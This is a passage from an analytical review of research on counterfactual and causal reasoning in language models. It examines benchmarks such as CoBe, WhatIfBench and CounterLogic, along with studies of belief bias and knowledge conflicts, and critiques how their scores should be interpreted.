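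Liu and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding endings that contained the usual stages of a story, such as a disruption, an attempt to deal with it and a new state of calm. The overall ratings rose to between 2.43 and 2.55. One of the researchers compared endings without knowing which model wrote each one, and preferred the new Llama to a version trained on human endings 72% of the time. In the story where Kimmy's plane crashes on the way to Paris, the retrained Llama wrote that searchers found the wreckage at the bottom of the ocean.

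That continuation is plausible, but it keeps almost nothing of the old ending. The human editor kept more by writing that Kimmy "had just wanted to see the museums and churches". The same thing happened across the test, where Llama's BLEU score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.34 to 0.09 after the reinforcement learning and Qwen's fell from 0.57 to 0.003. The models had become better at continuing a changed story but worse at editing the old ending to fit it, so their higher ratings are poor evidence of causal invariance.

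None of these experiments used a reasoning model. Girard and Piccardi name GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as stronger models they did not try, and Liu and colleagues turned off Qwen's written reasoning. The TimeTravel results therefore don't establish how well the strongest models rewrite stories. CoBe provides better evidence because it tests leading models from spring 2026 on a harder version of the task.

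### CoBe and the causes of a changed event

In TimeTravel, the change always comes in the second sentence, and the model rewrites only what happens afterwards. In CoBe, by Raghavan and colleagues, the change can come anywhere in the passage, even at the end. The model then has to keep whatever led up to the changed event, and anything unrelated to it, unchanged.

CoBe has 2,377 scenarios, averaging 38 words each, on subjects from medicine and engineering to the arts. Raghavan and colleagues wrote a core set themselves, used language models to produce variations, and checked the results by hand. In about half the scenarios, one event leads to the next in a simple chain. In others, several causes share an effect, one cause has several effects, or two things merely tend to occur together.

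Each scenario comes with three phrasings of the same request. One begins "Rewrite the original text, based on what would have happened instead had" and then states the change. The other two ask the model to rewrite the scenario to reflect what would happen if the change had occurred, or to illustrate what would have occurred.

CoBe gives each scenario a list of facts that should stay the same and a list of facts that should change. Claude Opus 4.7 checks the rewriting against both lists, rather than against a single correct text, and also checks whether words such as "because" and "despite" still make sense. A rewriting counts as correct only if it passes every check.

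#### The music and the clouds

In the story of Professor Vance and the comet, a model asked to rewrite the passage as if Vance had played classical music on his drive should keep the clouds. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead wrote that the sky "had remained perfectly clear", which is the mistake that the pattern-matching hypothesis predicts. A more charitable explanation is that Gemini may have taken the link between music and clear skies as a rule of the story, as in a fairy tale, because the passage says that the sky stays clear *whenever* he plays music. If asked directly, Gemini could presumably have said that music does not affect the weather. Even so, the passage only says that Vance "noticed" the pattern, and nothing else in it suggests magic, so keeping the clouds is the better answer.

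#### The broken femur

In another scenario, a surgeon sees a clear fracture in the left femur on a patient's MRI, so he schedules immediate surgery. The medical staff find everything in order and prepare the operating room. The task is to rewrite the passage as if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy instead.

The fracture came before the surgeon's decision and helped to cause it, so changing the decision should not remove the fracture. In Raghavan and colleagues' sample answer, the surgeon recommended physiotherapy despite the visible break, and the baffled staff reported the matter to the hospital's medical board. In Claude Opus 4.7's version, the bone "remained intact" and the patient had inflamed soft tissue instead, so physiotherapy was a sensible recommendation and the staff processed the referral.

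Claude's passage reads well and shows a good grasp of medicine, since physiotherapy suits an inflamed joint better than a broken femur, but it describes a different patient. Raghavan and colleagues imagine someone using the request to write a case study that teaches staff to report bad decisions. Claude's version would be useless for that because nobody in it makes a bad decision.

#### Error types and scores

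Raghavan and colleagues sorted the errors into five types:

- **Changing something that should stay.** The healed femur and the clear sky are examples.
- **Failing to change an effect.** If a bartender was mixing an Old Fashioned instead of a Margarita, the green citrus wedge on the floor should become an orange one.
- **Using the wrong connecting word.** Qwen 7B wrote that server temperatures remained stable "due to" a record heatwave, when it should have written "despite".
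- **Getting a quantity wrong.** If a studio streams a film on the day it opens in cinemas, its box office revenue should fall.
- **Losing track of unstated background.** Sato walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 8 AM, facing the sun. When the time changed to 6 PM, Llama 3 8B had her face the setting sun while still walking east.

The models' most common mistake was changing something that should have stayed the same. They made fewer mistakes with effects and connecting words. The larger models kept track of unstated background better than the small ones. GPT-5.4 Pro was the weakest of the three leading models on quantities, but better than average at leaving unrelated events unchanged.

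| Model | Rewritings that passed every check |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4% |
| Gemma 27B | 48.5% |
| Phi-4 | 43.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.6% |

The three leading models averaged 53.94%. Claude Opus 4.7 was both tested and used as the judge, but it scored lowest of the three, so the judging doesn't seem to have been biased in its favour. More surprisingly, Gemma, a far smaller model, scored only four points below Claude. Raghavan and colleagues conclude that making models larger does little for counterfactual reasoning. But the gap would also be small if large and small models both tended to interpret the requests in a way that counts as wrong on CoBe.

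### Did the models fail to reason, or read the request differently?

People often reason backwards from a counterfactual premise to what must have led to it, which philosophers call *backtracking*. Many people who were told that a competent surgeon would have recommended physiotherapy would suppose that the injury was less serious. Pearl's procedure rules out backtracking by leaving everything before the changed event as it was. CoBe's scoring follows Pearl, but the requests do not mention this rule.

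Backtracking is especially likely when the request changes the last event in a chain. In one scenario, a high carbon content makes steel brittle, and the alloy fractures during forging. Claude was asked to rewrite the passage as if the alloy had not fractured. It lowered the carbon content and made the steel ductile, which explains why the alloy survived. In the correct answer under CoBe, the steel stays brittle and survives anyway. In another scenario, faulty wiring and uncomfortable seats give an audience a terrible experience. Claude fixed the wiring and the seats to make the experience wonderful, which was also wrong under CoBe.

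In both cases, Claude evidently had information about which causes produced which effects, whether as a representation of causes or only as associations, because it could not have chosen such suitable repairs without it. Its mistake, if it was one, was to apply that information in the wrong direction. An editor given the same request might well do the same, because "rewrite" can be taken as a request for a coherent passage.

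Raghavan and colleagues reject this explanation because the three phrasings produced nearly the same scores. They argue that if the models were misreading the request, changing the wording should have changed the scores. But all three phrasings are requests for a rewrite, and none specifies that earlier events must stay fixed, so a model that backtracks on one would probably backtrack on the others. The similar scores show that the models behave consistently across these phrasings, not that they interpreted the requests as intended.

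Raghavan and colleagues also had three people judge 100 rewritings by one of the models. The AI judge agreed with the majority on 77. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, people accepted a rewriting that the judge rejected. The published figures imply that people passed 67 of the 100 and the judge passed 48. If the judge was equally strict with the leading models, people would have passed about 70% of their rewritings, compared with the judge's 54%. This estimate is rough because it applies 100 judgements of one model's work to three others.

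Raghavan and colleagues mostly side with the judge. They say that some disagreements turned on specialist knowledge the raters may have lacked, such as what a catalyst does in a chemical reaction, while others involved ambiguous passages or misplaced connecting words that the raters accepted. The judge may well be right about chemistry, but it is harder to see why its verdict should count over people's on an ambiguous passage, when the aim is to test how models respond to ordinary requests. The raters were also unanimous on only 65 of the 100.

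This check cannot show how people would understand the requests on their own, because the raters had learned CoBe's rule before they started. They had instructions to reject any rewriting that altered events the requested change would not affect. They also saw a worked example in which a hawk catches a mouse under clear skies, which leaves a wolf without food, and the request is to suppose that the wolf had found something to eat. A rewriting that made the skies cloudy counted as wrong.

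A few of CoBe's answers are doubtful even under its own rule. In one passage, somebody going to a temple for a morning ceremony hears that nearby parking fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. GPT-5.4 Pro was asked to edit the text to reflect plentiful parking all morning, a request that isn't phrased as a counterfactual. It had the person leave after sunrise. CoBe counted this as wrong, on the grounds that a morning ceremony requires an early start anyway. Most readers would surely take the parking as the reason for leaving so early.

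The simplest way to separate the two explanations would be to add a sentence to the request saying that everything before the changed event stays as it was. A sharp rise in scores would mean that most of the failures came from a different reading of the request, while little change would mean that the models have trouble keeping causes fixed even when told to. Raghavan and colleagues avoided such instructions because they wanted to test how models handle the way people normally talk.

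Backtracking cannot explain every failure. Sato cannot face the setting sun while walking east under any reading of the request. Backtracking also doesn't explain the clear sky above Professor Vance's observatory, because the weather did not cause his music. Models did poorly on scenarios of that sort, where two things merely occur together, and this is the best evidence in CoBe that they follow associations. But such scenarios make up only 4.8% of the benchmark. The overall score of 54% is much weaker evidence for the pattern-matching hypothesis, because backtracking would also produce the most common error, changing something that should stay the same.

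### Open "what if" questions

Other "what if" questions are about much larger changes, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" These questions have no single correct answer, so one good answer might describe the slower spread of mobile internet and another might describe how people would arrange to meet. *The Illusion of What If* introduced WhatIfBench to test whether models can give well-reasoned answers to such questions.

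WhatIfBench has 220 questions, of which 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 involve both. The researchers chose them from 611 candidates collected from public sources such as Quora, an alternate-history forum and the *xkcd* website's *What If* series. They kept questions with a clear counterfactual premise whose effects had to be followed through several steps.

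#### How an answer becomes a graph

The models answer in prose, and GPT-5.4 then turns each answer into a diagram of its reasoning. It splits the text into claims and draws an arrow wherever the answer connects one claim to another. Each arrow has a label, such as "cause", "result", "contrast" or "background". Only arrows that express a cause, condition, result or consequence count towards the score.

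GPT-5.4 next looks at each of those arrows and decides whether the answer explicitly supports it. The answer has to state both claims and make clear that one leads to the other. It is not enough for the link to be plausible, or for one event merely to come after the other. The *process score* is the share of causal arrows that pass:

process score = supported causal arrows / all causal arrows

GPT-5.4 also grades the answer from 1 to 10 on several requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The average, converted to a percentage, is the *rubric score*. The final score is the mean of the process and rubric scores.

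The table gives these scores for six leading models. The last two columns cover only each model's weak answers (those with a final score below 60). *Premise drift* means the answer departs from the counterfactual premise. A *causal gap* means it leaves out a step or includes an unsupported link. An answer can have both faults.

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final | Weak answers with premise drift | Weak answers with causal gaps |
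|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 38.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 35.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3 Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 38.6% | 66.5% |

Four smaller models scored between 41 and 44. All six leading models had higher process scores on science and technology than on history and society. *The Illusion of What If* attributes this difference to the more stable mechanisms of the natural world. Two prompting methods designed for counterfactual questions raised GPT-5.5's final score by only 2.63 and 1.35 points.

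#### What the scores measure

The process score measures whether an answer supports its own claims, not whether those claims are true. For example, if an answer clearly explained how the Moon's disappearance would make the tides stronger, that causal link would pass, even though the tides would become weaker. The rubric score can penalize such errors, but only if GPT-5.4 notices them.

Some of the causal gaps may come from errors in the diagrams GPT-5.4 drew, rather than from the answers. Three people checked the diagrams and found between 89% and 92% of the arrows valid. If GPT-5.4 draws an arrow that the answer never implied, that arrow should fail the next check and lower the answering model's process score for GPT-5.4's mistake.

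GPT-5.4 seems unlikely to have favoured GPT-5.5, a model from the same company. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as judge, the ranking stayed the same and the final scores changed by an average of only 0.63 points. GPT-5.4's final scores also correlated with people's scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between one person and another.

The rubric is demanding. Asked what would have happened if women had flown combat missions for the United States in the Second World War, a model answered that they would have eased the shortage of pilots without deciding the war. It said the larger effects would have been social, because women with combat records would have made it harder to exclude women from the armed forces after 1945. This sensible answer received only 50% on the rubric. It lost the most points for not explaining what earlier change in American society could have led the military to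 accept women as combat pilots, and it lost others for not comparing them with the Soviet women who flew in the war.

The prompt instructed the model only to answer "carefully and directly" and did not indicate that the rubric required either point. A historian might easily have left them out too. *The Illusion of What If* compares the models with each other, not with people, so it is hard to say whether a score of 64.62% is good or poor.

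WhatIfBench and CoBe also have opposite standards for whether an answer should explain how the change came about. Claude failed CoBe's surgery question because it invented an earlier difference to explain the surgeon's new decision, while the answer about pilots lost points on WhatIfBench because it omitted such an explanation for the military's new policy. Both standards are reasonable, since historians want to know how a change could have come about, while someone judging a surgeon wants to hold the patient's injury fixed. A model needs to recognize which kind of question it has received, but neither benchmark tests this directly.

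WhatIfBench may also measure general ability more than counterfactual reasoning. Its ranking of the six models almost matches their ranking on a general index of AI ability, with a correlation of 0.94. Causal gaps could also appear in explanations of real events, such as the causes of the First World War. The questions come from public websites, so a model might reproduce parts of an existing discussion instead of working out the consequences.

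Premise drift is more specific to counterfactual questions. A model may start with a world without smartphones and then assume that everyone has a map in their pocket, returning to the world that most of its training text describes. The pattern-matching hypothesis predicts this mistake, although people writing long answers make it too. The percentages in the table don't show how often premise drift happened overall, because they leave out every answer that scored 60 or more. The same six models gave the expected answer to between 90% and 93% of questions in IfQA, an older test of counterfactual questions with short, fixed answers. They can evidently keep to a counterfactual premise for a short answer, but they seem to have more trouble following its consequences through a whole essay.

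## Do models follow a false premise, or nearby words and stored knowledge?

If a model is asked to imagine a world without smartphones but still gives everyone a map in their pocket, stored knowledge has overridden the premise. Nearby words can also influence a model's answer, which is harder to notice because the answer is often right. Given the premise that cats are vegetarians, a model might predict that people would feed them cabbages. It may have worked out what vegetarian cats would eat, or the word "vegetarians" may have made "cabbages" more likely. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, ran three experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

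### The vegetarian cats

The experiments used GPT-2, GPT-3 and three models that fill in missing words: BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet. The models did not write answers. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to two possible words, and counted how often

log P("cabbages" given the context) > log P("fish" given the context)

The tests used 128 sentences from an earlier study of how people read counterfactuals, and 10,720 more generated from templates with different animals, foods and verb forms. The table shows the results for the generated sentences. A model that follows the premise should score high in the first and fourth columns and low in the others.

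| Model | "If cats were vegetarians": cabbages | "Because cats are carnivores": cabbages | "If cats were vegetarians ... In reality": cabbages | "If the pets were vegetarians ... In fact": fish | "Because the pets are vegetarians ... In fact": fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 29.5% | 51.9% | 35.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 2.5% | 28.0% | 47.6% | 32.2% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 14.3% | 39.4% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
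| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 26.5% | 57.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 15.6% | 58.1% | 41.4% | 32.3% |

The first experiment puts stored knowledge in conflict with the premise. Real cats prefer fish, so a model that relied only on stored knowledge would choose "fish" even when the premise was that cats are vegetarians. GPT-3 chose "cabbages" in 71.3% of the counterfactual contexts and only 2.5% of the factual ones. The other models also shifted towards "cabbages", though GPT-2 chose it only slightly more than half the time. But the word "vegetarians" appears only in the counterfactual context, so it could have caused the shift by itself.

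The second experiment keeps the word "vegetarians" but reverses the right answer. After the sentence about vegetarian cats, the text continues, "In reality, families feed cats with", which makes "fish" correct. A model that only reacts to "vegetarians" should still choose "cabbages". GPT-2 mostly did, and its rate of choosing the cued word fell only from 53.7% to 51.9%. GPT-3's rate fell to 28.0%, so it was responding to something besides the cue. On the original hand-written sentences, however, GPT-3's rate fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that the generated sentences were easier because the cue was further from the missing word.

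Stored knowledge favours the right answer in this second test, because real cats eat fish. The third experiment removes that help by replacing "cats" with "the pets", which could eat either food. It also mentions vegetarians in both contexts, so that only the grammar distinguishes them. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so people in fact feed them fish, while "Because the pets are vegetarians" implies that people feed them cabbages. GPT-3 chose "fish" in 47.6% of the counterfactual contexts and 32.2% of the factual ones, a modest difference but larger than any other model's. With no first sentence, it had chosen "fish" 73.8% of the time. The counterfactual sentence should not have lowered that figure, but the mention of vegetarians made GPT-3 more likely to choose "cabbages".

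GPT-3 did better on the hand-written version of this test, choosing correctly in 62.5% of the counterfactual contexts and incorrectly in 33.3% of the factual ones. These sentences contain cues for both answers. In one, the premise is that Helen's student loan had arrived and put her account in credit, and the model has to choose whether she was worried or happy when she checked her balance. "Student loan" could go with either word. Li and colleagues think the cues partly cancelled out, which gave the grammar more influence. The percentages are based on only 24 stories, so the gap between them is seven stories.

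Further tests with GPT-3 support this explanation. In one set of sentences about a pet that might have loved vegetables, GPT-3 chose "fish" in 34.8% of counterfactual contexts and 27.3% of factual ones. Adding "rather than meat" after "vegetables" should not affect the choice, but the rates rose to 48.5% and 47.0%, nearly eliminating the difference. Moving the meat to the start of the sentence, as in "If instead of meat, the pet had loved vegetables", reversed the difference, with 28.5% for the counterfactual version and 33.8% for the factual one. GPT-3 was still sensitive to grammar. Its rate for "fish" correctly dropped to 14.0% when the last sentence said that people "would feed" the pet, which signals that the sentence still describes the imagined situation.

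Li and colleagues also report that models overrode a fact more readily when they knew it well. For each sentence, they measured a model's preference between the two words with no premise and again with the counterfactual premise, and found correlations between the two measurements of 0.61 to 0.82. But they define this preference as the log-probability of the counterfactual word minus that of the factual word. A positive correlation could therefore mean that the model's default preference carried over when the premise was added, which would be the opposite of overriding it.

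Earlier tests lacked such controls. Li and colleagues list CRASS, a set of counterfactual questions that Jörg Frohberg and Frank Binder published in 2021, among several datasets on which a model might score well by using accidental cues. Similarly, the leading models' high scores on IfQA don't show whether they get their answers from the premise or from a nearby word.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

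People also find it hard to set aside what they know. "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk" is a valid argument, since the conclusion follows from the premises, but people tend to reject it because the conclusion is false. They tend to accept "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers", which is invalid but has a true conclusion. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives these examples and traces the research back to a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar tendency in language models.

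In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) built a test called CounterLogic to measure how much this affects models. Its 1,800 problems cover nine logical forms. Half the arguments are valid, and half of both the valid and invalid ones agree with known facts. The problems use simple categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, sometimes in the right order and sometimes inverted.

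Joishy and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model two premises: if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and some aircraft are not planes. They asked whether there are any cars that aren't vehicles. The correct answer is yes, because the "then" clause is false and so the "if" clause must be false too, but the model answered no. When they swapped "cars" and "vehicles", the correct conclusion became that some vehicles aren't cars, which is true in reality. The model now answered yes, although the logic was the same.

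Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models on CounterLogic and five other sets of problems. They asked the models for a chain of thought and told them to consider only whether the conclusion followed, regardless of whether the premises were true. On valid arguments, the models averaged 72% accuracy when the conclusion agreed with known facts and 58% when it didn't.

This 14-point gap is an average over sets of problems with very different results. On CounterLogic, the published scores average about 76% and 71%, so the gap is only four or five points. On a set of simple syllogisms, arguments with two premises like the one about whales, it is 27 points. For the other four sets, Joishy and colleagues had no labels showing which conclusions conflicted with known facts, so they asked the models to identify them. The conflicting and non-conflicting problems were not matched and may have differed in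 difficulty. In the two sets from the KNOT collection, conflicting cases outnumbered the others by about 15 to one. The syllogisms are therefore better evidence of belief bias than the overall average.

Negation made CounterLogic problems harder, with accuracy falling from about 84% on logical forms without it to 73% on forms with it. The accuracy gap between true and false conclusions exceeded 30 points for two forms, including the disjunctive syllogism, in which "A or B" and "not A" together imply B. Joishy and colleagues say that all nine forms showed a gap. But if two gaps were over 30 points and the average was under five, the other seven forms must have averaged a small gap in the opposite direction, unless the figures come from different sets of problems.

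Longer chains of reasoning did not noticeably widen the gap, which counts against the idea that models simply fail to follow unfamiliar arguments. On syllogisms with random strings of letters in place of the nouns, models did worse than on those with true conclusions but better than on those with false ones. A reasoner that used only the form of an argument would do equally well on all three. Stored knowledge evidently helped the models when it agreed with the conclusion and hindered them when it didn't.

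### Can models separate what is true from what follows?

Joishy and colleagues reduced the average gap from 14 to 7 points, and raised overall accuracy by 4 points, with a method they call Flag & Reason. They first asked the model whether the conclusion was factually correct, allowing only a yes or no answer. They then gave it the argument in the same conversation and asked whether the conclusion followed. On valid syllogisms with false conclusions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 99.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 65.9% to 97.5%, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 91.7% to 76.1%.

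The improvement disappeared when Joishy and colleagues put both questions in one prompt. They suggest that answering the factual question separately lets a model acknowledge the conflict and then set it aside. Alternatively, the first question may clarify the second, since someone who has just asked whether a statement is true presumably wants to know something else next. On either explanation, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could already do the logic. Their earlier errors show that they did not consistently use a general procedure for judging arguments, but not that they lacked one.

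Something similar happens with stories about causes. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had a language model write stories from chains of events, some of which contradicted common sense. In one, a woman's stressful job makes her lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her happiness improves her thinking. The tested model then has to say whether the stressful job leads to increased happiness in the story. The story implies that it does, although stored knowledge suggests otherwise.

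They also built stories from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims taken from the web. Some used sentences that a model had written, and others used the original sentences. These are the accuracies for pairs of events that agreed or conflicted with the model's stored knowledge:

| Stories | Direct question | Chain of thought | List of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
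| Model-written, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Original sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Original sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

In the last column, the model first wrote out the whole chain of causes in the story. Yamin and colleagues then read the answer off that chain without asking the model again. The high scores mean that the model could extract a surprising chain of causes from the text, even though it often ignored that chain when answering a direct question.

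Another shortcut was to take the event mentioned earlier in a story as the cause of the later one. This fails when a story gives causes in reverse order. One story, for example, begins with a charity fundraiser, then explains that a wine tasting made it possible and that an art exhibition led to the wine tasting. GPT-4o often got such stories wrong, and made more mistakes as they grew longer. Writing out the causal chain again solved most of the problem. But when GPT-4o received both the chain it had written and the original story, it went back to relying on the order of telling, even though it had the right information, and the improvement disappeared.

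The conflict scores probably make the models' reasoning look worse than it was. Yamin and colleagues count the first event in a chain as a cause of every later one, but causation doesn't always carry through a chain. If a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves her life, few people would say the boulder caused her to survive. One of the CauseNet chains runs from streambank erosion to higher prices, and a careful reader might accept every link but doubt that erosion causes higher prices. The list method avoids this problem because it only checks which event comes first in the chain. The poor results on stories told in reverse order are harder to explain this way, because the models did much better on the same chains told forwards.

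### Changing one fact and keeping the rest

To answer a counterfactual question about the real world, a model has to accept the premise and keep using stored knowledge that the premise doesn't affect. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but remember that the tower is in Paris.

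They asked GPT-4o and the reasoning model GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about causes, after a premise of one of four kinds:

- **The premise agrees with stored knowledge.** Excessive rain causes flooding, so does it cause damage to infrastructure? Accuracy was between 90% and 100%.
- **The premise adds something new.** Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, so does it improve his health? Accuracy was between 60% and 75%.
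- **The premise contradicts stored knowledge.** Excessive rain causes deserts to expand, so does it promote the growth of cacti? Accuracy fell to near 50%, which is what guessing would produce.
- **The premise is irrelevant.** Fatty food causes heart attacks, so does excessive rain cause flooding? Accuracy was high, and GPT-5 was almost perfect.

Some of the errors in the third result may be reasonable answers to odd questions, which are less clear than those about the Eiffel Tower. If heavy rain expanded deserts, the extra desert might suit cacti but the rain might still harm them, and the premise doesn't settle which effect would be stronger. The standard prompt also told the models to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which encourages using the stored knowledge they were supposed to override. Language models generated the contradictory chains from instructions such as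 finding an event whose effect is "the opposite of what it should be".

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning raised its accuracy on new information to about 90%, but helped only slightly with contradictions. Fine-tuning also made Llama 3.1 8B worse at ignoring irrelevant premises. Commercial models' training rewards factual accuracy, which might make them less likely to follow false premises. Yamin and colleagues therefore also trained small models from scratch to find the cause of the errors.

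These models learned an artificial world with arbitrary entities and relations. A fact such as "a has relation r to b" can combine with "b has relation s to c" to give an inferred fact about a and c. After learning to make such inferences, the models received further training on counterfactual premises. Yamin and colleagues divided these equally into three types, for which they give everyday equivalents:

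- If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? The premise changes the first step, and stored knowledge supplies the second.
- If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? Stored knowledge supplies the first step, and the premise changes the second.
- If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The premise changes nothing, so the answer is still France.

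The models quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This works for the second type of question, where "Italy" is both in the premise and the correct answer. It fails on the third type, where it gives "Canada". The models never did well on those questions, although a third of the training examples were of this type. "Italy" here works much like "vegetarians" in the cat experiments. A correct answer about the Eiffel Tower is weak evidence of counterfactual reasoning unless the model also gets the New York question right.

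A comparison group that learned to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary, factual inferences reached 100% accuracy, so the extra training hadn't erased everything the models had learned before. The models had difficulty learning when to use the premise. GPT-2 had a similar problem with the TimeTravel stories, where it learned to copy the old endings.

When Yamin and colleagues mixed counterfactual examples into the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type of question. The models learned faster if a special marker identified the counterfactual examples. So a small GPT-style model can learn to apply a premise selectively with suitable training. Since ordinary text also contains some counterfactuals, this weakens the argument in *Better Think Thrice* that models learn only the factual side of a question. However, the artificial world had only two-step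 inferences and each premise changed a single fact, so the result doesn't show that training on ordinary text is enough to teach this skill.

### Policies with surprising effects

Stored knowledge can also mislead when the true answer is surprising. In a study from Israel, daycare centres introduced fines for parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Without the fines, fewer parents would have come late, but someone relying on common sense would predict that more would have.

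*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested four models on 40 such cases from published research in economics and social science, sorted by whether the finding was obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. It found that asking for a chain of thought helps much more when the finding matches intuition, and concluded that models have the relevant knowledge but can't fully override their initial intuitive answers.

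The detailed results support this only in part. Fourteen of the cases were yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer was always no. The models' 98.7% accuracy on these means little, because a model that always answered no would score 100%. The other 26 cases asked whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. Across all the prompts, the models got 68.2% of these right when the finding was obvious and 69.0% when it was counter-intuitive. If intuition were the main source of error, the models should have done much better on the obvious cases.

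Many errors more likely come from the form of the question. Smaller classes in Tennessee helped pupils, so the expected answer for a world without them is "decrease". A model that has learned this finding could still answer "increase" by giving the effect of the policy instead of the effect of removing it. It could also answer that nothing would have changed, in the sense that pupils would have gone on as before. The two prompts that gave the best results included an instruction to reason and an explicit request for the counterfactual direction or prediction, so part of the improvement may have come from a clearer question.

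Whether a case is intuitive still seems to affect accuracy once the question is clear. With a chain of thought, accuracy was 83.8% on counter-intuitive cases and about 97% on the rest, as calculated from the published averages. With the plainest prompt, it was 70% and about 73%. But only eight of the 26 cases were counter-intuitive, and two of them were especially hard. Averaged over all models and prompts, accuracy was 39% for the daycare fines and 38% for laws that let people carry concealed handguns, whose effect on crime researchers still dispute.

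Accuracy on the eight counter-intuitive cases also varied widely between models, from 43.2% for GPT-4.1 to 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 94.5% for GPT-5.2. Over all 40 cases, GPT-5.2 scored 96.3%, while three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine scored between 63% and 65%. So a strong model can give the surprising answer, but it may be recalling that answer, because Yanjie He deliberately chose prominent studies that were likely to be in the training text. The paper's evidence against simple recall is that the number of citations did not predict accuracy, but a test with 40 well-known cases could easily miss such a relationship.

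### Reasoning models

Reasoning models did much better on some of these tests. Joishy and colleagues tested two, OpenAI's o3-mini and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. On the syllogisms, o3-mini scored 89.7% whether the conclusion was true or false, and the Llama version scored 98.6% and 97.6%. The other nine models averaged 96% when the conclusion was true and 63% when it was false. Flagging the conflict first barely changed the reasoning models' overall scores, as we would expect if they already separated truth from validity. Both still had gaps of 8 to 16 points on two of the sets without matched problems.

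Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and found that they scored an average of 10.8 points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap almost vanished among the best models, at 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-Next Thinking, another reasoning model, had a gap of 28 points, which at first looks like severe belief bias.

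That figure probably arose because the model rejected most arguments and most conclusions were labelled unbelievable. Poddar and colleagues included syllogisms with invented words such as "blargs" and counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 58 of the 76 valid arguments and 64 of the 84 invalid ones had "unbelievable" conclusions. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% where logic and belief agreed and 26% where they conflicted. Qwen3-Next Thinking accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. Accepting arguments at those rates regardless of content would produce a gap of about 30 points, slightly more than the model's actual gap. The model evidently rejected far too many valid arguments, but these results give no reason to think that belief was the cause.

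A related test is whether models revise their beliefs when given new evidence, since this also requires them to set aside what they previously accepted. *DERELAB* (2026) found a significant bias towards earlier beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering reduced the bias.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues report a different kind of error. They gave models arguments that start from an obvious truth, such as that two and two don't make five, and conclude that "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Most people reject this because the sum has nothing to do with the car. But in textbook logic, "if A, then B" means only "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. The four reasoning models in the study almost always accepted such arguments. One was told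 that the Eiffel Tower is not in London and concluded that if the tower were in London, Socrates was born in Greece.

This is close to the reverse of belief bias, since the models followed a formal rule to a conclusion that common sense rejects. The rule would be useless for counterfactual reasoning because it makes any conditional with a false premise true. Counterfactual premises are assumed to be false, so "if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived" and "if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, he would have died anyway" would both be true. Philosophers developed possible-worlds accounts partly to avoid this result.

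Reasoning models may not treat every "what if" question this way. Ozeki and colleagues asked whether one statement follows from another, which sounds like a question from a logic course, and their example uses the indicative "if 2 + 2 equals 5" rather than "if 2 + 2 had equalled 5". The models' answer is correct under the classical rule. The result also doesn't favour the pattern-matching hypothesis, because a system that had learned the rule and one that had memorized the textbook derivation would give the same answer.

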